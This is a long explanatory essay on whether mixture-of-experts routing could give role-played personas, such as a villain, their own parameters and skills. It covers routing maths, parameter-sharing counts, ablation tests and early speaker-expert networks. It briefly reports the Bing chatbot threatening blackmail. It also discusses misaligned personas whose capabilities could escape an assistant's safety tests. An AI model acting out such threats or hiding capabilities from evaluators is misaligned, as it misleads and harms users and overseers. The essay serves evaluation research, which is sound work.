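# Whether mixture-of-experts routing could give personas separate computational machinery

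## How a mixture-of-experts model works, and what separate machinery for a persona would mean

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network whose layers each contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each piece of input. A small learned function in each layer, the router, selects which experts to run. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the routers make a new selection for every token. Developers use this design because it lets them add parameters, the learned numbers that store the model's information, while keeping the computation per token roughly the same. A dense model has no routed experts and uses all of its parameters for every token. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the mixture-of-experts design as ubiquitous among large language models.

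A mixture-of-experts model answers as a polite assistant by default, but on request it can write lines for other characters, such as a pirate or a poisoner. Because different tokens go through different experts, these characters might in principle use different parameters, and a villain might use some that the assistant never does. Testing whether this happens requires knowing what a layer does with a token, how much of the model every token shares, and what observation would show that a skill belongs to only one persona.

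### Personas, and why their machinery matters

A persona is a character whose words the model produces. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as role-playing whatever character the text so far implies. Companies use the prompt and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to try to make that character friendly and helpful. But the training text is full of novels, screenplays and news stories, and a conversation can lead the model to play a different character. In February 2023 users reported that the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine had threatened one of them with blackmail and declared its love to another. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model without fine-tuning has no true self underneath these characters, though later theories of what a persona is differ. A misaligned persona is one that pursues or endorses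 harmful goals the model's developers did not intend.

A chatbot that is only playing a villain can still do harm. Shanahan and colleagues warn that if a chatbot can send email or move money, its role-played fraud costs the victim real money. How much harm the villain could do depends on its abilities, which is why the machinery matters. If the same parameters produce the villain's words and the assistant's, then any skill the assistant has in chemistry or hacking is also available to the villain, even if the villain's motives are only an act.

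With separate machinery, that inference would no longer hold in either direction. A villain could have a skill that never shows up when developers test the assistant, or be unable to use a skill that the assistant has. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the whole model's capacity is at least the sum of its characters' capacities. Either case is compatible with this claim, which doesn't specify how much of the whole any single character can use.

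### One layer, step by step

The model looks up a vector for each token of text in a table of embeddings. This vector, the token's hidden state, passes through the layers in turn, and each layer adds another vector to it. The equations below follow the general form in *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which also leaves out the normalisation steps. In them, $x_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$ as it enters a layer.

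Attention comes first. It gathers information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and adds the result to the hidden state:

$$h_t = x_t + \text{Attention}(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Attention is the only step that lets one token's hidden state depend on another's. If the prompt describes the speaker as a poisoner, that information reaches the reply's tokens through attention.

The router then scores every expert for this token:

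$$r_t = W h_t$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per expert. Expert $i$'s score is the dot product of its row $w_i$ with the hidden state, so the score is high when the hidden state points in the direction of that row. Top-k routing runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. A softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one, sets how much each chosen expert's output counts.

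Models differ in the details of this step. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, has 8 experts per layer and runs 2. It applies the softmax only to the two highest scores, so scores of 2 and 1 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27 (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). OLMoE, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, has 64 experts per layer and runs 8. It applies the softmax to all 64 scores and keeps the eight largest weights, which therefore add up to less than one (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*).

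Each chosen expert $E_i$ is an ordinary feed-forward network. It takes in the hidden state and produces a vector of the same length. The layer multiplies these vectors by their weights $g_{i,t}$, sums them, and adds the sum to the hidden state:

$$y_t = h_t + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k(r_t)} g_{i,t}\, E_i(h_t)$$

The result $y_t$ becomes the next layer's input $x_t$. After the last layer, another table, the unembedding, converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A token's expert path is the sequence of experts that process it across the layers.

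Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. Dai and colleagues include them because tokens sent to different experts often need the same common knowledge, and without a shared expert, several experts may each learn their own copy of it. Muennighoff and colleagues tried a shared expert, found it ineffective, and left it out of OLMoE. So in some models several experts may well hold the same knowledge, which makes it harder to claim that the knowledge belongs to only one persona.

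Personas in a mixture-of-experts model would still share attention, the embeddings and the hidden state, which serve every token. Each expert's output goes into the same vector that the next layer's attention reads. If a villain spoke and the assistant then replied in the same conversation, the assistant's tokens would attend to hidden states that the villain's experts had helped produce, even if the two personas never used an expert in common.

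The second is that the router sees nothing except the hidden state. It gets no label with the name of the character, so a persona can change the choice of experts only by changing $h_t$. Concretely, take the same word in two conversations, and write $h$ for its hidden state when the assistant says it and $h + p$ when the villain does, where $p$ is whatever difference the persona makes. Suppose that for the assistant expert $j$ outscores expert $i$. The order flips for the villain only if

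$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot p \;>\; (w_j - w_i)\cdot h$$

That is, $p$ has to point along the difference between the two router rows and be large enough to overcome the lead that the word and its ordinary context already give to $j$. A researcher could easily read a persona off the hidden state even if it had no effect on routing, because it could lie in a direction that raises all the scores equally or doesn't change them. Reversing the order of two experts' scores matters only if it moves an expert into or out of the top $k$ or noticeably shifts the weights.

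Wang and colleagues point out that because the router is a linear map, tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. In the five models they measured, tokens with very different hidden states sometimes got similar scores too. They also showed that context can change which experts process a word. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they compared the word "apple" in an everyday passage with "apple" in a passage about code. The first layer used largely the same experts for both, and the overlap shrank in later layers, after attention had mixed more of the surrounding text into the hidden state. A persona is also part of the context, so the mechanism needed for persona-dependent routing exists. But the experiment doesn't show how strongly a persona affects routing, since switching from fruit to code changes the meaning of "apple" and switching speakers may not.

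### How much every persona shares

Experts hold most of a model's parameters, but they make up a smaller fraction of what any one token uses. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) defines a model's active parameters as those of the chosen experts plus the rest of the network, which is always in use. Let $S$ be the size of this always-used part, $n$ the number of experts per layer, $k$ the number that run, and $e$ the size of one expert summed over all layers. (Expert 5 in one layer has no special relation to expert 5 in the next; the sum is only a convenient unit.) Then

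$$\text{active} = S + k\,e \qquad\qquad \text{total} = S + n\,e$$

Subtracting the active count from the total gives $e = (\text{total} - \text{active})/(n-k)$, and $S$ follows. The values of $S$ below are calculated from the developers' published counts and dimensions. The developers do not quote $S$ in this form.

Muennighoff and colleagues give OLMoE 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion. So $e = 5.6/56 = 0.1$ billion, the eight running experts account for 0.8 billion, and $S$ is 0.5 billion, or 38% of the active parameters. The published figures are rounded, but the model's dimensions give nearly the same result. Each expert has three 2,048-by-1,024 matrices in each of 16 layers, or about 101 million parameters. Attention has 268 million, the two vocabulary tables have 103 million each, and the routers have 2 million. That makes $S$ about 0.48 billion, or 37%, and these counts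 reproduce both published totals.

For Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues report 13 billion active parameters out of 47 billion. Subtraction gives an $S$ of about 1.7 billion, and calculating it from the model's dimensions gives 1.6 billion. Both are about an eighth of the parameters a token uses. This share is so much lower because each Mixtral expert has 5.6 billion parameters, nearly as many as the whole of OLMoE.

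OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists attention, embedding and expert parameters separately, which allows a direct check on a more recent pair of models.

| Model | Experts per layer | Experts run per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Shared part $S$ | $S$ as share of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 6.9B | 1.3B | 0.48B | 37% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 47B | 13B | 1.6B | 12% |
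| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 20.9B | 3.6B | 1.2B | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 116.8B | 5.1B | 1.5B | 30% |

(The rows aren't perfectly comparable. OpenAI leaves the input embeddings out of its active count, on the usual reasoning that a token only looks up one row of the table, and Muennighoff and colleagues put theirs in. By OpenAI's method OLMoE's share would be about 32%.)

Two personas with no expert in common would still share all of $S$. In OLMoE, $S$ makes up over a third of the parameters used to produce each word. $S$ would be larger in a model with shared experts, because the model always uses them.

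OLMoE's 64 experts per layer could supply at most eight personas with no overlap, and each persona would then have to run the same eight experts in a layer on every token. That would effectively be a 1.3-billion-parameter dense model, without the benefit of having many experts. Splitting the experts between two personas would be less wasteful. Each persona could then draw on 32 experts per layer, or 3.7 billion parameters in all, about 13% of which would be common to both. The shared fraction therefore depends on whether one counts the parameters used for a single token or all the parameters available to a persona.

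Parameter counts are also a poor measure of importance. Attention accounts for 268 million of OLMoE's 6.9 billion parameters, about 4%, but without it no token would have any information about the rest of the text, including who is speaking. Two personas might also use the same experts in different combinations, with distinct expert paths but no expert that serves only one of them. Dai and colleagues calculate that there are 4,426,165,368 ways to choose 8 experts out of 64 in a single layer. Personas that differed in this way would run different computations, but a developer could not remove the villain by deleting experts, because the assistant would need them too.

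### What it would take to own or lack a capability

A persona owns a capability when the parameters that implement it are used only for that persona. A persona lacks a capability when the model has it but cannot use it while voicing that persona.

These definitions involve both storage and access. Storage is where a skill's parameters are, whether in attention, in a few experts, or spread across most of the network. Access is whether the model can use those parameters while it voices a given persona. A skill can be stored in a distinct place and still be available to every persona. Suppose a few experts held nearly all of a model's knowledge of organic chemistry, and the routers sent every chemical term to them no matter which persona was speaking. The assistant and the villain would then be equally good at chemistry, and neither would own the skill. A persona owns a skill only if the skill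 is stored in a distinct place and no other persona has access to it. Whether a persona lacks a skill depends only on access, so it could happen even in a dense model, which has no experts.

The simplest way to look for experts that belong to one persona is to count how often the router picks each expert. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) does this for languages, calling an expert "language-exclusive" when one language dominates its routing frequency beyond a set threshold. One could define persona-exclusive experts in the same way, but routing frequency would not show what those experts contribute to the persona's abilities. A villain uses different words from an assistant, so the router would often pick an expert that mostly handles threats and archaic insults for villain text, even if that expert contributed to no dangerous skill. Conversely, an expert that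 the router rarely picks might perform the one step that a dangerous skill depends on. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) lists among its limitations that expert sets derived from routing frequencies are correlational.

A better test is ablation, which means switching off part of the network to see which behaviour depends on it. Take a set of experts $E$, a test of some skill, and two personas $P$ and $Q$. Let $A(P)$ be the model's score on the test while it voices $P$, and $A_{-E}(P)$ its score with the experts in $E$ switched off. For $P$ to own the skill, removing $E$ must hurt the skill under $P$ and spare it under $Q$. The size of the effect is a difference of differences:

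$$D = \big[A(P) - A_{-E}(P)\big] - \big[A(Q) - A_{-E}(Q)\big]$$

For example, if the villain's performance falls from 80% to 30% and the assistant's only from 80% to 78%, then $D$ is 48 points, and the villain's performance depends on experts that barely affect the assistant's. If both fall from 80% to 40%, $D$ is zero because the skill depends on those experts equally for both personas.

$D$ alone can mislead, because two different situations can produce similar values. In the first invented case, the assistant still scored 78% without $E$, so it also has the skill, presumably through another copy of the kind that Dai and colleagues describe. The villain has a separate copy of the skill rather than an ability the assistant lacks. Now suppose the assistant had scored 25%, which is chance on a four-option test, both with and without $E$. $D$ would be about the same size, because the assistant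 had no skill to lose. This case is more worrying for safety, because a test of the assistant would have missed the skill entirely. The raw scores are needed to tell the two cases apart.

Removing experts can also cause general damage. If a villain persona depends on certain experts for its manner of speech, removing them might garble all its output and lower its chemistry score too. So the experimenter also needs to test a second skill, which should survive the removal under $P$, and to compare the results with those from removing other expert sets of the same size that $P$ uses about as often. If the experimenter removes an expert by deleting its routing score, top-k routing selects the next-ranked expert, which may hold much of the same information, and the test will understate what the missing expert did. Keeping the expert selected but setting its output to zero avoids this substitution,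 but gives later layers a kind of hidden state that never occurred in training.

Neuropsychologists have used the same logic for decades, with brain lesions in place of ablations. In a classical dissociation, a patient fails at one task and manages another. *Travel Planning Ability in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* reports a stronger pattern, a double dissociation, in which two patients were each impaired in the kind of planning that the other could still do. The paper also follows earlier work in requiring that the gap between a patient's two scores be compared with the gaps in a group of healthy controls. $D$ and the matched ablations serve the same purpose here. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains that if one lesion impairs one function and spares another, and a second lesion does the reverse, one can assume that the two brain areas are relatively independent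 in function.

That inference has critics. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites older research that found double dissociations in distributed networks, including artificial ones, that had no separable modules. A large $D$ would therefore be weak evidence that a villain has a separate module. This may matter less for the question of danger than for theories of the brain. If a developer can remove a set of experts so that the villain loses a skill and the assistant keeps it, that is useful whether or not the experts form a module in the strict sense. But without a real boundary, a result for one villain and one set of questions may not carry over to another villain.

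Showing that a persona lacks a skill requires a separate test, because a low score can have two causes. Suppose the model plays a farmhand who never went to school, and it gets a chemistry question wrong. The farmhand's hidden states may not activate the relevant parameters, in which case the persona lacks access to the skill. Or the model may work out the right answer but write a wrong one to suit the character. Such acting offers no protection, since a small change to the prompt could bring the skill out. The experimenter has to ask for the persona's best effort in many ways before concluding that it cannot do better.

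A mixture-of-experts model allows a further check that a dense model does not. Researchers can raise the router's scores for chosen experts, as Islam and colleagues do, to make the farmhand use the assistant's chemistry experts. If the farmhand's chemistry score then rises, the model had the skill stored and routing was keeping the farmhand from using it. If the score stays at chance, the problem is more likely in the shared part of the model. For example, the hidden state may no longer carry the information those experts need.

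## Early networks whose experts divided by speaker, 1989 to 1992

Around 1990, speech researchers built networks in which each expert was a recogniser for one person's voice. These networks worked well and are the closest early precedent for a model with one expert per persona. But the researchers had assigned the experts to speakers in advance, and the gating network, an early form of the router, did not consistently follow those assignments. When a different group let training determine the division, the experts specialised by vowel rather than by speaker, unless the gate received the speaker's identity as input.

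### The Meta-Pi network

John Hampshire and Alex Waibel of Carnegie Mellon University wanted a network that could tell apart the Japanese consonants /b/, /d/ and /g/ for several speakers. They started from the time-delay neural network that Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1989) introduced in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*. Nakamura and Sawai (1990), who later re-tested the Meta-Pi design in Japan, give the time-delay network's dimensions in *Speaker-Independent Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*. It takes in 150 milliseconds of sound as 15 frames, each with 16 frequency bands. Each unit in the first hidden layer reads three neighbouring frames and applies the same weights at every position in time, so the network can detect a pattern whether it comes early or late.

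A network of this kind got about 98.5% of consonants right when it learned and was tested on a single speaker. One network for six speakers managed only 95.9%. Hampshire and Waibel, in *The Meta-Pi Network* (1990), set out to get the single-speaker rate back without giving up the other voices. Their speakers were four men and two women, all professional announcers, who supplied roughly 200 training and 200 test examples of each consonant apiece. (Hampshire and Waibel (1992) later published a full-length journal article under the same main title.)

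The Meta-Pi network has six modules, one per speaker. Each module is itself a bundle of three time-delay networks that learned with different error measures and whose outputs it adds together. A gating network of the same type receives the same sound and gives module $k$ a weight $M_k$. If $\rho_{k,n}$ is module $k$'s output for consonant $n$, the whole network's output is the weighted average

$$O_n = \frac{\sum_k M_k\,\rho_{k,n}}{\sum_k M_k}$$

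Hampshire and Waibel first trained each module on its own speaker. They then trained the gate on speech from all six speakers, using only the error in the final choice of consonant and no speaker labels. In Nakamura and Sawai's description, the modules' weights stay fixed during this second stage, so the gate can only learn how to combine the six trained modules.

The gate's training signal follows from how the average responds to one weight:

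$$\frac{\partial O_n}{\partial M_k} = \frac{\rho_{k,n} - O_n}{\sum_j M_j}$$

Raising a module's weight pulls the average towards that module's output. Suppose the sound is a /b/, so the /b/ output should be 1, but the average is 0.7. Training then increases the weight of a module that outputs 0.9 and reduces the weight of one that outputs 0.4. This calculation doesn't depend on whose voice the module originally learned from.

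The finished network scored 98.4%, almost the single-speaker rate. It usually blended several modules. It could recognise the speaker and use only that speaker's module, but it picked out a single module for fewer than 30% of utterances. Hampshire and Waibel inspected the gate's first layer of weights and found that it responded to broad features of the voice, such as low-frequency energy, which indicated a man, and a relatively high third formant (a resonance of the vocal tract), which indicated a woman. The gate had therefore learned to group the speakers by sex, and it singled out one person only when the sound was distinctive.

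### The speaker whose module went unused

The gate could depart far from the original assignment of modules to speakers, as it did for one of the four men, whom the researchers call MHT. Like the other five speakers, he had a module pre-trained on his own voice. Once the gate was trained, the network never used that module for any speaker, even MHT. It processed his speech with a changing blend of the other men's modules and identified 99.8% of his consonants correctly.

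Hampshire and Waibel explain this by how little MHT's module added to the others. It was good on his own speech, which made up a sixth of the training data, and poor on the rest. The other men's modules could together already handle his speech, so giving weight to his module gained nothing. The other five speakers didn't rely solely on their own modules either. Over 70% of utterances used blends, so borrowing from other speakers' modules was normal, and MHT was the extreme case.

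His voice may also have been easy to recognize with experts borrowed from other speakers. Nakamura and Sawai's data include a speaker with the same code, and he scored highest of their six training speakers in all four modular networks they built.

The ablation test from the previous section would give an odd result here. Switching off MHT's module would change nothing, because its weight is already zero. Switching off the other three men's modules would presumably ruin his score, because the network relies on them to recognise his speech. His own module is a working recogniser for his voice, but the gate never learned to use it. Hampshire and Waibel did not run this experiment.

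### How much the division by speaker contributed

The network that scored 98.4% made about three-fifths fewer errors than the one that scored 95.9%, but the two differ enormously in size. Hampshire and Waibel, in *Connectionist Architectures for Multi-Speaker Phoneme Recognition*, report several designs in between.

| Network | Connections | Score on six speakers |
|---|---|---|
| One time-delay network | 6,233 | 95.9% |
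| Bundle of three networks, each for all speakers | 18,700 | 97.1% |
| Speaker networks joined at their upper layers | 37,400 | 96.3% |
| Speaker modules, gate trained to identify the speaker | 144,000 | 98.3% |
| Meta-Pi | 144,000 | 98.4% |

The bundle of three has no speaker modules, yet it gets nearly half of the improvement. Among the larger designs, the one with a gate trained explicitly to name the speaker is effectively tied with Meta-Pi. They differ by a tenth of a point, or about four sounds out of 3,600. Identifying the exact speaker seems to have added nothing beyond a rough sense of the type of voice.

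Nakamura and Sawai's re-test produced less favorable results for the speaker modules. They used one time-delay network per module instead of three, and their Meta-Pi scored 96.9% on the six speakers it had learned from. They then widened the first hidden layer of an ordinary single network until it had about 43,000 connections, slightly fewer than their Meta-Pi's 48,000. It scored 97.6%. The gap was much larger on four speakers neither network had trained on, where Meta-Pi scored 82.0% and the wide network 93.8%. This was a poor result for Meta-Pi, whose inventors had hoped it would adapt quickly to new voices by blending old ones. The earlier success with MHT evidently did not carry over to new speakers, perhaps because the gate had trained on his speech but not on theirs.

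They concluded that dividing a network by speaker did little for accuracy beyond adding capacity. In another of their designs, which started from speaker modules and then retrained the whole network, the division did make learning faster and steadier. They attributed the lower Meta-Pi score mostly to their simpler modules, so this isn't an exact replication. Still, it suggests that a network with enough parameters has no strong need for separate speaker machinery, even when voices differ as much as men's and women's do.

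### Experts that compete for cases

Hampshire and Waibel decided which module would learn which speaker. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), wanted the experts to find their own division of the work, and they noticed that a blended output gets in the way of this. With gate weights $p_i$ that add up to one, expert outputs $o_i$ and a correct answer $d$, the error of a blend is

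$$E = \Big\|\,d - \sum_i p_i\, o_i\Big\|^2$$

Suppose the right answer is 1, and two equally weighted experts output 1.8 and 0.2. The blend is exactly right and the error is zero, although neither expert is any good alone. Each has learned to cancel the other's mistake, and if one changes, the other has to change too. Experts that learn this way tend to work in crowds. (Meta-Pi escaped the problem because its modules had learned separately before anyone blended them.)

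The remedy was to make each expert answer for the whole output. Jacobs and colleagues treat the gate's weights as the probabilities of picking one expert, and in the version they used for their experiments the error is

$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d - o_i\|^2}$$

An expert's training signal is then its own error, $d - o_i$, multiplied by its share of the credit for the case:

$$h_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d-o_i\|^2}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d-o_j\|^2}}$$

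If two experts have equal gate weights and squared errors of 2 and 4, the exponentials are 0.37 and 0.14, so the better expert's share is 0.73 and the worse one's is 0.27. Multiplying these shares by the sizes of the errors (1.41 and 2) gives an adjustment of 1.03 for the better expert and 0.54 for the worse one, so the better expert learns about twice as much from this case. Jacobs and colleagues also considered a simpler competitive error, the weighted average of the experts' squared errors. With equal gate weights, training on that average adjusts each expert in proportion to its error alone, so the worse expert would have changed more.

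The gate learns from the same shares. It raises an expert's score in proportion to $h_i - p_i$, here 0.73 minus 0.50, so it gives the better expert more weight on similar cases. If the gate weights move to 0.7 and 0.3 and the errors stay the same, the better expert's share rises to 0.86. A small early lead therefore grows until one expert handles nearly all cases of that type. The other expert gets almost no signal from those cases and can improve on others.

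In this procedure, what counts as a "type" of case depends on which cases a single expert can handle well together and which the gate can tell apart. The procedure does not refer to speakers or vowels.

### Whether the experts divided speakers or vowels

Jacobs and colleagues tried the method on four vowels spoken by 75 men, women and children. The experts and the gate received only two numbers per vowel, its first and second formants, and each expert could draw only a straight line between classes. The experts specialised by vowel, and none specialised in men or in children. One learned to separate the vowel of "heed" from that of "hid", and one or two others separated the remaining pair.

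All the systems, including ordinary networks of similar size, got 90% of the test cases right. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the training data as the ordinary networks. A later re-implementation, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, reproduced the division of front and back vowels between experts but not the speed-up.

Two of the same researchers, Nowlan and Hinton, then varied what the gate received in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (1991), which used ten vowels from 75 speakers. When the gate and the experts both received only the formants, the experts again divided the vowels, this time by tongue position, and a single expert always handled all four front vowels. The experts divided the speakers instead when the gate received only a code for the speaker's identity and the experts still received the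 formants.

The experts divided the speakers mostly into men, women and children. In the typical run that Nowlan and Hinton describe, the percentages work out to one expert serving 27 of the 32 men along with 5 women, another serving 13 of the 15 children along with 8 women, and a third serving 12 women and a man. Three more experts shared the remaining nine speakers, and one of those three served one child and nobody else. So training can produce an expert that serves only one source without anyone assigning it, but in this run that happened for only one of the 75 speakers.

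Nowlan and Hinton also reused existing experts for new speakers. For each of five people outside the training set, they chose an expert using one utterance of each of three vowels, then tested it on the person's other 17 utterances. The error rate was 6.4%, not far above the 4.6% for speakers in the training data. This was much better than Nakamura and Sawai's result with new speakers, though the tasks differed and Nowlan and Hinton's system had a few labelled examples from each person for choosing an expert.

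### What made division by speaker possible

The gate's input probably mattered most. A gate that receives only a speaker code cannot send one person's "heed" and "hid" to different experts, so it can only divide the work by speaker. The comparison is imperfect because Nowlan and Hinton used 20 small experts in the formant-only version and 10 larger ones in the other, but expert size alone seems unlikely to have produced the switch. Meta-Pi's gate had to infer the voice from sound, which was feasible because 150 milliseconds of speech contains strong cues to the speaker's sex. A language model's router also receives no speaker code, and a written word by itself may contain no cue to who is supposed to be saying it.

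The ratio of speakers to experts also mattered. Hampshire and Waibel had a module for each of their six speakers. With 75 speakers and ten experts, most speakers had to share an expert, and the useful groups turned out to be men, women and children. If personas behaved similarly, one might expect an expert for something like "hostile speech" long before an expert for a particular villain.

The experts in all these systems were also complete networks. Each went from input to answer without sharing layers with the others, whereas the experts in a modern language model sit between shared attention layers. Hampshire and Waibel could therefore imagine a recogniser that added a module for an unfamiliar voice and deleted one that had become redundant, without changing the others. But every module did the same job, recognising sounds such as /b/, for different speakers. A persona with a capability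 of its own would have to do something that the others could not do at all.

Finally, nothing in the training penalised an idle expert. The weight on MHT's module could drop to zero, and in the mixtures of four or eight experts that Jacobs and colleagues trained, the weights on all but two or three always did. This also allowed an expert to specialise in very few speakers. In Nowlan and Hinton's run, one expert handled 43% of the speakers while another handled a single child. A rule that every expert must be equally busy would have forced more speakers onto that child's expert.

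## Language-model experts that follow tokens and syntax, 2017 to 2024

From 2017, researchers built language models with far more experts in a single layer than the speech networks had, and let training divide the work among them. When they checked which text went to which expert, they found that the division mostly followed words and grammar. Over the next seven years, opinions changed several times on how much the surrounding text affected the routing. This matters a lot for personas because, if the router uses only the current word, a villain and an assistant who use the same word will get the same expert.

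### Experts for grammatical roles

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built an English-to-French translation model with a layer of 2,048 experts in its encoder, the half that processes the English sentence. Four experts ran for each word. To find out what an expert did, they ranked the words in a batch of training text by the weight the router gave that expert, then listed the top words with their neighbours. Of the three lists they published, one contained words about research and innovation, and another words for speed, such as "rapid", "swift" and "quick". The third, for expert 752, consisted of ten instances of "a", mostly in phrases like "plays a critical" and "taken a leading". They concluded that experts become highly specialised by syntax, meaning or both.

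Expert 752 evidently depended on context and not just on the word "a", probably in part because the model had so many experts. Training forced every expert to process the same number of words, so a word that makes up a fraction $f$ of the text must be spread over at least $fn$ of the $n$ experts. "A" is roughly 2% of English text, or about 40 of the 2,048 experts, and context is an obvious way to divide the word among them. In a layer of 8 or 32 experts, a single expert could process every "a".

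Three experts out of 2,048 is thin evidence, though, and a list of an expert's ten strongest cases can look tidy even if the rest are a jumble. (The list for the speed expert already includes "volatile" and a piece of "recurrent".)

In *ST-MoE* (2022), researchers traced tokens by hand through a model with an encoder and a decoder, each with six expert layers of 32 experts. During training the encoder read passages with stretches blanked out, and the decoder wrote the missing text. Some encoder experts mainly processed punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names or numbers. One verb expert received "died", "falling", "identified", "fell" and "closed". Every encoder layer also had at least one expert for the markers that stood for the blanks. But the researchers had selected these examples, and many other experts showed no clear pattern.

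They found no meaningful specialisation in the decoder. They used entropy to measure how widely each layer spread the blank markers over its experts. Entropy reaches its maximum of about 3.5 when all 32 experts share the markers equally. The encoder layers scored between 1.2 and 2.2, and every decoder layer scored 3.4. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the effective number of experts, which is about 3 to 9 in the encoder and 30 in the decoder.

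The team suspected that the training task had kept the decoder's experts from specialising. Under that task, the decoder's router had fewer tokens to divide at a time, and a larger share of them were markers for blanks. That explanation looks right, because later models that consist only of a decoder and train mainly on ordinary text did develop specialised experts. A chatbot writes text as a decoder does, so the earlier result seems to be weak evidence that a persona's lines would go through no particular experts.

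The same team also trained a multilingual version and found no sign that its experts divided by language, though they had thought this might happen. One expert processed "for" along with the French "pour", and others handled numbers or names in several languages. The team attributed the lack of division to load balancing, which they applied within small groups of texts. Each group contained only a few languages, so every expert had to process all the languages. Like a persona, a language is a property of a whole passage, so this was an early hint that routing might not follow such properties even when they are obvious from the text.

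### The search for subject experts

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Mixtral's experts specialized in subjects such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. They ran the model on sections of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and counted how often the router chose each of the eight experts in the first, a middle and the last layer. To their surprise, the counts were very similar for scientific papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The only exception was a set of mathematics problems, for which the counts differed slightly. Jiang and colleagues attributed the difference to the problems being synthetic and covering a narrow range of language.

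These counts rule out a biology expert in the layers they cover, but subject matter could still affect routing in ways they don't show. If an expert processed the nouns in biology abstracts and the verbs in philosophy papers, its totals for the two might be the same. A persona could likewise change which words go to an expert without changing how many do.

Jiang and colleagues did see regularities in syntax. In samples of text, the indentation in code always had the same first-choice experts, particularly in the first and last layers. The Python word "self" and the English word "Question" often went through a single expert even though each spanned several tokens.

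They also measured how often two consecutive tokens got the same expert. If the router chose at random, the first choice would repeat one time in eight, or 12.5%. The chance that two neighbours had at least one of their two experts in common would be

$$1 - \frac{6}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{7} \approx 46\%$$

because the second token would have to avoid both of the first token's experts. The ranges below cover eight sections of the Pile.

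| | Chance | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first-choice expert | 12.5% | 13.6–14.9% | 23.6–28.4% | 19.7–26.3% |
| At least one expert in common | 46% | 44.9–49.9% | 61.6–67.0% | 44.5–53.6% |

Consecutive tokens have the same first-choice expert about as often as chance would give in Mixtral's first layer, and about twice as often in the middle layer. Unequal use of the experts could explain only a little of this increase. If one expert received 20% of the tokens and the other seven shared the rest equally, the chance rate would rise only from 12.5% to 13.1%. So something that lasts longer than a single token affects Mixtral's routing, which persona-specific routing would require, but it might be only a word split into several tokens or a run of indentation. Even in the middle layer, the first choice still changed at about three tokens in four. A persona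 normally lasts for a whole reply, so an expert reserved for a villain would have to stay selected far longer than Mixtral's experts did on ordinary text.

The subject patterns may be weak partly because the router makes a new decision at every token. Experiments in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) suggest that routing a whole sequence at once can produce weak specialisation by topic.

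### Routing by the word itself

A month after the Mixtral paper, *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presented the strongest version of the view that experts follow words. The team trained a family of open models from scratch and analysed one with 32 experts in each expert layer, two of which ran per token. They compared its routing across several ways of dividing up text, from broad to narrow.

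The source of a text, such as books, code or web pages, made little difference to routing. Expert 21 got somewhat more code and expert 10 somewhat more of the books, but most experts had no specialty. The programming language also made little difference. Routing did differ between human languages, unlike in the earlier multilingual result. On a collection of TED talks translated into 12 languages, simplified and traditional Chinese both went heavily to experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean shared expert 14. Different languages mostly use different tokens, so Xue and colleagues asked whether the tokens themselves caused the pattern.

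Xue and colleagues found that individual tokens went to a few fixed experts almost regardless of context. The token "ed" can end "preferred" or "led", and "an" can be a word of its own or the start of "another", yet each went to the same few experts wherever it occurred. Similar words often went to the same expert. "Have", "has" and "had" were among the top tokens of expert 30, and "can", "will" and "would" were among those of expert 31. The top tokens of expert 21 included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in code and mathematics. Xue and colleagues concluded that code went to expert 21 because of these common symbols rather than its subject matter.

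They called this context-independent specialisation, and suggested that developers could remove the trainable router after the warm-up phase of training. *ST-MoE* had already cited work in which a fixed random assignment to experts performed competitively with learned routing. If developers fixed the assignment by token, a persona could affect routing only through its choice of words.

The assignments also formed early. Xue and colleagues compared checkpoints from different points in training and found that the routing of "ed" and "an" hardly changed, even after they had sharply reduced the share of code in the training text and switched to a different training objective. They proposed that once one expert has been trained on a token, sending that token to an expert that hasn't makes the prediction worse, so training pushes the router back to its earlier choice.

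This may overstate how settled routing is, since the comparison of saved copies relied on two example tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues later measured how early routing settles more systematically in OLMoE, by counting how many of the eight experts chosen for each token partway through training were also among the eight chosen at the end. The overlap was up to about 60% after 1% of training, against 12.5% by chance, and up to about 80% after 40%. Routing takes shape very early, but a substantial minority of choices changed later, and the first layer settled much more slowly than the others.

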